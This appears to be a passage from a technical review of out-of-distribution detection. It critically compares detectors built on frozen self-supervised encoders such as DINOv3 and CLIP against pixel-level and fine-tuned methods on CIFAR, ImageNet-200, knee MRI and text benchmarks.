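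The class lists appear to contain a mistake, since "minivan" is in both the ID and the near-OOD classes. If the eight near-OOD classes are equally large and Forte scores the minivans among them like typical ID images, the highest possible AUROC is about 0.94. The best combinations are close to that.

CLIP, the strongest single encoder in this ablation, is not strictly self-supervised, because it learned from captions people wrote. The hypothesis of Ganguly and colleagues is specifically about self-supervised learners, but the ablation gives no particular reason to prefer such learners.

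In another test, Ganguly and colleagues kept Forte's statistics but replaced its three encoders with DeiT, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images. On CIFAR-100, the larger of two DeiT models had an AUROC of 0.871 and the smaller 0.826. They infer that training with something close to labels makes features less informative. But the lower score could also be due to other differences. DeiT was trained on about 1.2 million images, against 142 million for DINOv2 and hundreds of millions for CLIP, and it was one encoder in place of three. Ding and colleagues compared DINO with two encoders of the same architecture that were trained with labels, and one of the two did better than DINO.

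Both DeiT models also had an FPR95 of 99%, worse than the 92% that Ganguly and colleagues report for the raw pixel likelihood. At least 5% of CIFAR-100 images therefore look more typical than nearly all CIFAR-10 images, though the AUROC can still be 0.871 if most CIFAR-100 images look clearly unusual. DeiT with Forte's statistics would be useless to someone who needed to catch 95% of images from new classes, even though its AUROC is far above that of any pixel detector built on Glow.

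The DeiT test supports the weaker claim that semantic features make near-OOD detection much easier. Even with the smaller model, Forte's AUROC is more than 0.25 above DoSE's. Testing the stronger claim, that pixel models fail because they model pixels, would require a version of Forte that counts neighbours among pixel values, with the same batch and the same fitted model. Ganguly and colleagues report no such test. If the AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell to about 0.57, most of the gain would come from the features. A much higher score would mean that part of the gain comes from the batch and the neighbour counts.

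### Generated dogs

Ganguly and colleagues also used Forte to tell real photographs from generated ones. They took ImageNet's golden retriever photographs as the ID data and generated new retriever images with Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-to-image diffusion model. In one set-up, the model altered real photographs, with a strength setting that controlled how far the result could depart from the original. In the others, it started from a caption of a real photograph or from the class name alone.

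As a baseline, they fitted the same kinds of density model directly to CLIP features, without the neighbour statistics. The table gives AUROCs.

| Source of the generated images | Density model on CLIP features | Forte |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph altered at strength 0.3 | 0.612 | 0.683 |
| Photograph altered at strength 0.5 | 0.595 | 0.829 |
| Photograph altered at strength 0.7 | 0.612 | 0.942 |
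| Photograph altered at strength 1.0 | 0.602 | 0.981 |
| Caption of a real photograph | 0.807 | 0.968 |
| Class name | 0.757 | 0.983 |

All of these images are supposed to show the same breed of dog, so there is no new class to detect. CLIP features alone cannot explain Forte's scores, because the baseline also uses them and does little better than chance on the altered photographs. The difference must come from the neighbour statistics, the batch or the two additional encoders.

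Forte may be responding to a lack of variety. When Ganguly and colleagues plotted the CLIP features, the real photographs were the most spread out and the images made from the class name were the least. As the strength setting rose, the altered photographs moved towards the most common kinds of image. A single generated retriever could then have ordinary features but too many near-copies in the batch, which would shrink the ball around it and lower its recall. If so, Forte would detect a folder of generated dogs much more reliably than a single generated dog. This may also explain why Forte's AUROC exceeded 0.97 on volleyballs, where the images made from the class name were nearly all alike.

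*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) lists recall among the measures that are not robust enough to outliers. The original measure describes whole datasets, but a single image can show the same weakness, because an isolated test image has a very large ball, which can contain many reference points however odd the image is.

### One knee scan from another

The last experiment used magnetic resonance images of knees from two public collections, FastMRI and the Osteoarthritis Initiative. Ganguly and colleagues treated FastMRI scans as ID and Osteoarthritis Initiative scans as OOD, in three pairings. The two sets in each pairing were matched on fat suppression, so that both used it or neither did. With a mixture of Gaussians, the AUROC was at least 0.999 in all three pairings. With a kernel density estimate, it was between 0.960 and 0.980 and varied considerably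 across random seeds.

In one pairing, the two sets of scans had the same slice thickness, image size and general type of scanning sequence. They differed mainly in the timing of the sequence, which changes how bright each tissue looks. The collections come from different studies, so the patients and scanners may also differ. But every image shows a knee, and Forte's task was not to find a disease that the reference scans lacked.

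Ganguly and colleagues regard this sensitivity as useful, and for some purposes it is. A model trained on one hospital's scans can fail on another's because of small differences in protocol that people hardly notice, and Forte could detect these differences before anyone relies on the model. The same sensitivity would be a problem for someone looking for unfamiliar diseases, because a harmless change of scanner settings could trigger an alarm for every patient.

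The result also conflicts with Ganguly and colleagues' claim that self-supervised representations extract semantic information and discard confounding features such as textures and backgrounds. An encoder that kept only the object could not separate two sets of knee scans. The encoders evidently keep enough information about brightness, texture and image quality for a sensitive statistic to detect, as the ImageNet-C score also suggests.

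They may also lose information a doctor would consider essential. A density model using features from DINO, which, like Forte's encoders, learned from everyday images, separated tumours from healthy tissue with an AUROC of only 0.613. That test used a different encoder and scored each image separately, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But features learned from everyday images can apparently reveal the timing of a scanning sequence more clearly than they reveal cancer.

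## Larger frozen encoders and the errors that remain

Forte keeps its encoders frozen, with no further training on the ID data. A few years earlier, this would have looked like a poor choice for near-OOD detection. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took vision transformers pretrained to classify ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned all their weights to classify CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then scored images by the Mahalanobis distance from their features to the nearest class mean.

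With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, a base-size transformer detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.984. With the datasets swapped, its AUROC was 0.955, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier result. At a threshold that detected 95% of CIFAR-100 images, a slightly stronger version wrongly rejected 6.9% of CIFAR-10 images.

Fort and colleagues credited the fine-tuning for much of this. Their main illustration plots sunflowers and turtles from CIFAR-100 with automobiles from CIFAR-10 as the OOD class. The pretrained transformer already put the three classes in separate clusters, but the automobiles got clearly larger Mahalanobis distances only after fine-tuning. Three classes are weak evidence, but a later measurement also supports the claim. When Barkley and colleagues left a similar transformer frozen and used no CIFAR labels, it detected CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of only 0.869.

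Labels seemed to matter during pretraining too. A fine-tuned DINO encoder, pretrained without labels, scored 0.888 with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. A transformer pretrained with labels scored 0.931 when Fort and colleagues stopped its fine-tuning early, at about the DINO encoder's accuracy. They describe both as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but DINO's public encoders were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which has about a tenth as many images, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data.

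### Two scores for frozen features

In May 2026, Barkley and colleagues tested whether newer encoders still need labels or fine-tuning. Most of their results use DINOv3. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained this self-supervised encoder with seven billion parameters, then distilled it into smaller networks trained to reproduce its features. Barkley and colleagues used the small (S), base (B) and large (L) versions and took one feature vector $z = \phi(x)$ per image from each frozen encoder $\phi$.

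Their simpler detector is a squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features of all ID training images together. The small constant $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ keeps the matrix invertible. Without labels there are no class means, so frogs and lorries share one mean.

Scoring images by their distance from the overall mean of the ID features can fail when those features form two tight clusters. The mean then lies in the empty space between them, and a new class exactly there would look more typical than any real ID image. This is less likely with ten classes in a feature space with several hundred directions. The class means span at most nine directions, and a new class will probably also differ from all ten classes in some of the others.

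The second detector, ReSCOPED, computes the SCOPED ratio on features instead of pixels. Barkley and colleagues train a small diffusion network, with about 8 million parameters, on the features of the ID training images. At a noise level $\sigma$, this network gives the slope $s_\theta(z,\sigma)$ of the features' log-density and, as in SCOPED, an estimate of its curvature $\kappa(z)$. The detector flags an image if its ratio $T(z) = \lVert s_\theta(z,\sigma)\rVert^2/\kappa(z)$ is rare among the ratios of ID training images.

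The Mahalanobis distance depends on the overall spread of the features, while $T$ depends on the shape of the density around one point. ReSCOPED drops the sign factor and the pair of noise levels that made the pixel version erratic. Barkley and colleagues chose one noise level, about 0.1, by testing on SVHN against CelebA, and kept it for everything else. Using OOD data for this choice, though from a far pair, probably matters little, because a broad range of noise levels worked about equally well across 59 combinations of encoder and task.

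### From small to large

The table gives AUROCs for both detectors. CIFAR-100 is the OOD set for CIFAR-10, and SSB-Hard and NINCO are the OOD sets for ImageNet-200.

| Encoder | Detector | CIFAR-100 | SSB-Hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | Mahalanobis | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| DINOv3-S | ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.617 | 0.612 |
| DINOv3-B | Mahalanobis | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| DINOv3-B | ReSCOPED | 0.919 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
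| DINOv3-L | Mahalanobis | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |
| DINOv3-L | ReSCOPED | 0.969 | 0.855 | 0.910 |

Larger encoders do better on every near set. Since all three sizes learned from the same teacher, extra training images cannot explain the improvement.

Frozen features now perform nearly as well as fine-tuned ones, but only at the large size. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, DINOv3-L puts 3.0% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.6% for the fine-tuned base-size transformer. DINOv3-B, which is a fairer comparison because it is closer in size to the fine-tuned model, gets 7.7% wrong. In the harder direction, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ReSCOPED on DINOv3-L reaches 0.943, compared with 0.955 with fine-tuning.

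A perfect score on this pair is probably out of reach. Fort and colleagues found a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer among the CIFAR-10 test images, and many vans labelled as automobiles in CIFAR-10 would pass for buses in CIFAR-100. One of the researchers did the task by hand, picking out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture, and scored 0.959. That score is the average of the accuracies on the two datasets, because the answers were yes or no. Someone who also rated their confidence in each answer might have scored higher.

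The DINOv3 encoders look less impressive on ImageNet-200. DiffPath, a pixel-level diffusion method, averaged 0.845 over SSB-Hard and NINCO in earlier tests, a figure that Barkley and colleagues leave out of their comparison. DINOv3-S and DINOv3-B both average less than this with either detector. Only DINOv3-L is clearly better, at 0.887 with the Mahalanobis distance. An encoder trained on more than a billion images therefore needs its large version to beat a pixel-level model here, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such models are hopeless on near-OOD data.

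Contamination is a smaller problem with ImageNet-200 than with all of ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet-1K object in about 41.6% of the clear cases they inspected in SSB-Hard, but most of those objects belong to classes outside the 200. If those objects are spread evenly over the thousand classes, only about 8% of the images contain an ID object, and a perfect detector could still score about 0.96.

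Differences in image resolution could also reveal which images are OOD, as they did in one of Heng and colleagues' tests of DiffPath. Barkley and colleagues adopted the same remedy, shrinking CelebA's faces to 32 pixels before enlarging all images to the encoder's input size. The near pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, never had this problem because their images start out the same size. For ImageNet-200, Barkley and colleagues resized each image straight to 224 pixels, which leaves traces of any differences in original size or compression. These traces are more likely to help detection on NINCO than on SSB-Hard, which comes from the same collection as ImageNet-200.

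### Whether the choice of detector still matters

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as encoders improve. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between the two detectors falls from 0.093 with DINOv3-S to 0.037 with DINOv3-B and 0.005 with DINOv3-L. ReSCOPED is the worse detector with the small encoder but the better one with the base encoder. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the gap never exceeds 0.004, so the evidence for a trend across sizes comes from ImageNet-200 alone. Comparing encoder generations gives some further support. At base size, the gap on CIFAR-100 is 0.076 with the original DINO, 0.058 with DINOv2 and 0.004 with DINOv3.

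Two detectors can have the same AUROC and still miss different images, so this does not show that they have become interchangeable.

A newer or larger encoder does not always help. With the Mahalanobis distance, DINOv2-B detects CIFAR-100 better than DINOv3-B does (AUROC 0.952 against 0.923). But DINOv2-B scores only 0.829 on the house numbers in SVHN, lower than it scores on CIFAR-100 and lower than DoSE scores on SVHN using a pixel-level model. DINOv3 fixes this problem, although its AUROC on SVHN falls from 0.997 to 0.983 as the encoder grows.

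The text experiments are similarly mixed. Barkley and colleagues averaged a language model's internal features over all the words in each text and applied the same two detectors. One test used CLINC150, where the ID data are requests to a digital assistant and the OOD data are requests of kinds the assistant does not cover. The other used film reviews from SST as ID data and text from other collections as OOD data.

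| Language model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The detectors again score about the same on the largest model. On CLINC150, the nearer of the two tests, the largest model beats the best fine-tuned BERT in the comparison, which scores 0.821. On SST, the much older BERT is still the best of the four models with the Mahalanobis distance, and fine-tuning raises its score to 0.981.

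### What an oracle can separate

Even with DINOv3-L, between 9% and 15% of pairs on ImageNet-200 are in the wrong order. These errors could mean that the new classes have the same features as the old ones, or that the features differ but the detector doesn't use the difference. To distinguish these possibilities, Li and colleagues train a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ID and OOD images and test it on other images from the same two sources. A real detector would not have OOD images from the test source to train on.

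They also give the Mahalanobis distance some help. They find the principal components of the ID and OOD features together, which are the directions in which the features vary most, and keep the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever number gives the best AUROC. Writing $A$ for AUROC, the error of the ordinary distance then splits into

$$1 - A_{\text{Maha}} = (1 - A_{\text{oracle}}) + (A_{\text{selected}} - A_{\text{Maha}}) + (A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{selected}}).$$

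The term $1 - A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the error from indistinguishable features. The middle term is the error from irrelevant features, and the last term is the remaining error.

The classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks is an extreme case of indistinguishable features. It detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, so a better detection score could not have improved the result much.

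Irrelevant features do their damage by adding noise. Suppose the ID features are standard Gaussian in $d$ directions, and a new class is shifted by a distance $\delta$ in one of them. The shift adds $\delta^2$ to the average squared distance, but random variation in the other directions also makes that distance fluctuate. The AUROC is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4d + 4\delta^2}}\right),$$

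where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With $\delta^2 = 30$, this is 0.97 for 32 directions and 0.68 for 1,024. A linear classifier that has found the right direction scores above 0.999 in both cases.

Selecting the components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average for four networks trained on ImageNet-1K. But the selection does not transfer to other OOD data. With a small vision transformer, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals worse. Choosing the components therefore requires knowing what the OOD data will be.

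Li and colleagues then compared twelve models of different sizes. As model size increased, the error from indistinguishable features on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly and was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 encoder. The best of six detectors stayed well below the oracle, and selecting components closed much of that gap.

The 5% is the error that remains for linear classifiers. A more flexible oracle might lower it, so they go too far in calling it irreducible. A linear oracle can miss differences that the Mahalanobis distance catches. For example, if a new class has the same mean as the ID data in 768 directions but 20% more variance in each, a linear classifier does no better than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.99.

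An experiment by Fort and colleagues serves as a similar oracle for the CIFAR datasets. They trained a linear classifier on a transformer's features, using all the ID training images and a few labelled images of each OOD class, and scored each test image by the total probability the classifier assigned to the ID classes. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data.

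| OOD images per class | Frozen transformer | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.997 |

With 100 examples per class, the frozen features reach 0.977, so most of the information needed to tell the datasets apart was present before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made that information far easier to find, since one example per class was then enough to reach 0.987. With 100 examples per class, fine-tuning also cut the remaining error from 2.3% to 0.3%.

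All of this is consistent with Barkley and colleagues' finding that the total error falls as the encoder grows. They don't show which kind of error remains, but running the oracle on DINOv3-L would. The agreement between their two detectors isn't enough to identify it, because irrelevant directions could be hurting both.

### Which directions carry the difference

Which directions are irrelevant depends on the encoder. Janiak and colleagues write the Mahalanobis distance to a class mean $\mu_k$ as a sum over the principal directions $u_i$ of the ID features:

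$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\big(u_i^\top (z-\mu_k)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Dividing by the variance $\lambda_i$ gives the most weight to directions in which the ID features hardly vary. This hurts detection if those directions contain only noise, but for some encoders they contain most of the signal. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the distance using only some of the directions. A few encoders did nearly as well with a small number of high-variance directions, while others needed almost all of them. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K had its lowest error rate with mostly low-variance directions. Keeping only the leading components, as Li and colleagues did, would probably remove the directions that work best for that encoder.

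Pretraining data also made a large difference. The table gives the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over five OOD sets, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. All these encoders finished training on ImageNet-1K's labels, but some first trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K or a large part of it.

| Encoder family | ImageNet-1K labels only | Broader labels first | Broader labels first, large version |
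|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 45.7% | 35.7% | 25.3% |
| DeiT3 | 43.3% | 37.6% | 36.6% |
| CLIP | 40.2% | 33.5% | 29.7% |
| EVA02 | 37.6% | 40.8% | not tested |

Broader labels helped three families and slightly hurt the fourth. Adjusting the detector made less difference. Janiak and colleagues rescaled each feature vector to $z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$, which changes its length but not its direction, and chose $\beta$ for each encoder using only ID data. This lowered the average FPR95 across all twelve encoders from 37.2% to 35.3%.

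The choice of detector still mattered in their results. On the large DeiT3 encoder, the rescaled Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 33.4%, while a detector based on the largest class score had 65.9%. Barkley and colleagues compared two detectors that both fit a model to the features, so the convergence they found may not extend to detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence.

A better score may also provide some of the benefit of fine-tuning. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID data, helped most with encoders not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. With it, they sometimes matched or beat their fine-tuned counterparts on NINCO. But it needs class labels to compute the class means, so it can't be used with only unlabelled images.

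### New classes among the pretraining images

A class counts as new in these tests if it is missing from the ID data. It may still be common in the encoder's training data, and for DINOv2 it very likely is. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced the encoder, describes searching a large pool of web images for the four closest matches to each image in ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet collection from which both SSB-Hard and ImageNet-OOD come. *Evaluating General Purpose Vision Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) puts the number of images chosen for their similarity to ImageNet at roughly 100 million of the 142 million training images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes the whole collection as "closely aligned with downstream classic vision evaluation tasks". DINOv2's training images therefore probably included several close matches for almost every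 photograph in SSB-Hard.

DINOv3's collection is larger and less tied to benchmarks. Siméoni and colleagues selected 1,689 million images from a pool of public Instagram images, which *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) puts at roughly 17 billion. They also mixed in ImageNet-1K, which supplied a tenth of the training batches. The selected Instagram images almost certainly include bicycles and tulips, which are both CIFAR-100 classes.

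There is good evidence that such exposure can help. Li and colleagues tested 54 classifiers with ImageNet-1K as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data. AUROC was much higher for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the OOD images, although these models were hardly more accurate on ImageNet-1K than the best of the others. Their pretraining used labels, so they had already been trained to recognise the classes that count as new in the test. Janiak and colleagues' gains from broader labels may partly have the same cause, since SSB-Hard is one of their five OOD sets.

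Fort and colleagues showed even more directly that an encoder can contain knowledge of the "new" classes. They gave CLIP only class names, without training it on CIFAR images, and compared each test image with the names. With just the CIFAR-100 names, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.695. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names as alternatives raised this to 0.947. Adding a made-up alternative to each name instead ("the opposite of" the class) gave 0.614, so the gain came from the real names, which let CLIP use what it had already learned about the OOD classes.

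Exposure can also make detection worse. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, froze encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained a linear classifier on the features of the ID data. They scored images by the classifier's confidence. Their familiar OOD set was ImageNet-30, which contains new photographs of 30 ImageNet-1K classes. The table gives AUROCs for small vision transformers with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

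| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-30 (familiar) |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.757 | 0.895 |
| iBOT, without labels | 0.744 | 0.555 |
| DINO, without labels | 0.733 | 0.566 |

The self-supervised encoders are close to the one trained with labels on CIFAR-10 but barely better than chance on ImageNet-30, even though they trained on photographs of exactly those classes. Miyai and colleagues explain that training with labels pulls the images of each class into a tight cluster, so an OOD class seen in pretraining usually lies away from the regions the classifier assigns to ID classes. Self-supervised training spreads the same images out, and some land inside those regions.

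They propose ignoring the classifier and measuring distances between features, as the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores do. That is probably good advice, but their data make detection look easier than it is. CIFAR images are blurrier than ImageNet photographs because they are enlarged from 32 pixels, so a distance score could separate the two sets by sharpness alone. They also define familiarity partly by image quality. They count CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar because of its low resolution, although ImageNet-1K contains many dogs, birds and lorries.

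Exposure to the new classes during training cannot be the main reason why features beat pixels on CIFAR-100. CSI trained its encoder on CIFAR-10 alone, without labels, and reached an AUROC of 0.892. Exposure is also evidently not enough by itself. DINOv3-S, distilled from a model trained on over a billion images, scored 0.864 with either detector, and the three DINOv3 encoders' AUROCs on NINCO range from 0.700 to 0.908 although they share a teacher. Exposure may still account for much of the improvement from about 0.89 to 0.97 on CIFAR-100.

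A direct test would remove every image of the OOD classes from the pretraining collection and train the encoder again. None of these studies does that, presumably because retraining is expensive. A test without retraining would use photographs of things that did not exist when the collection was made. Medical images come close to this, because DINOv2's collection probably contains very few of them. Ding and colleagues' poor result on tumours, using features from the original DINO, suggests how badly an encoder can do on images unlike those it was trained on.

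### Whether such a detector is unsupervised

Barkley and colleagues accurately call their detectors "label-free", since the detectors use no labels for the ID data and DINOv3 was trained without any. Papers use "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" more loosely. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) calls its detector "fully self-supervised" because the detector makes its own OOD examples by mixing ID features, even though it starts by training a classifier on class labels.

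Human categories can also enter through the choice of images. DINOv2 was trained without labels, but its web images were selected using ImageNet, whose categories people had chosen. An encoder trained on that selection is likely to be good at the distinctions people thought worth naming, which are the ones near-OOD benchmarks test.

Training an encoder on images of the OOD classes is still different from outlier exposure. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow to give general photographs a low likelihood, so the training specified which images to reject. A frozen encoder may have trained on thousands of tulips, but nothing in its training marked them as OOD, and the same encoder can serve a detector for which tulips are the ID data. Whether an image is OOD depends on the data the detector was fitted on, so flagging tulips in a collection of animal photographs is a fair task whatever the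 encoder trained on. But the high scores are a less reliable guide to how the detector would handle something that hardly anyone has photographed.

Fort and colleagues make a similar point about their own test, in which a person sorted the images by hand. The person had no CIFAR training data, only the class names and a lifetime of seeing animals and vehicles, and the paper compares that experience to the breadth of pretraining. Having seen foxes before would not disqualify a person from the test. But people can also recognise that an object is unlike anything they know, and a test on CIFAR-100 does not measure whether an encoder's features allow that.
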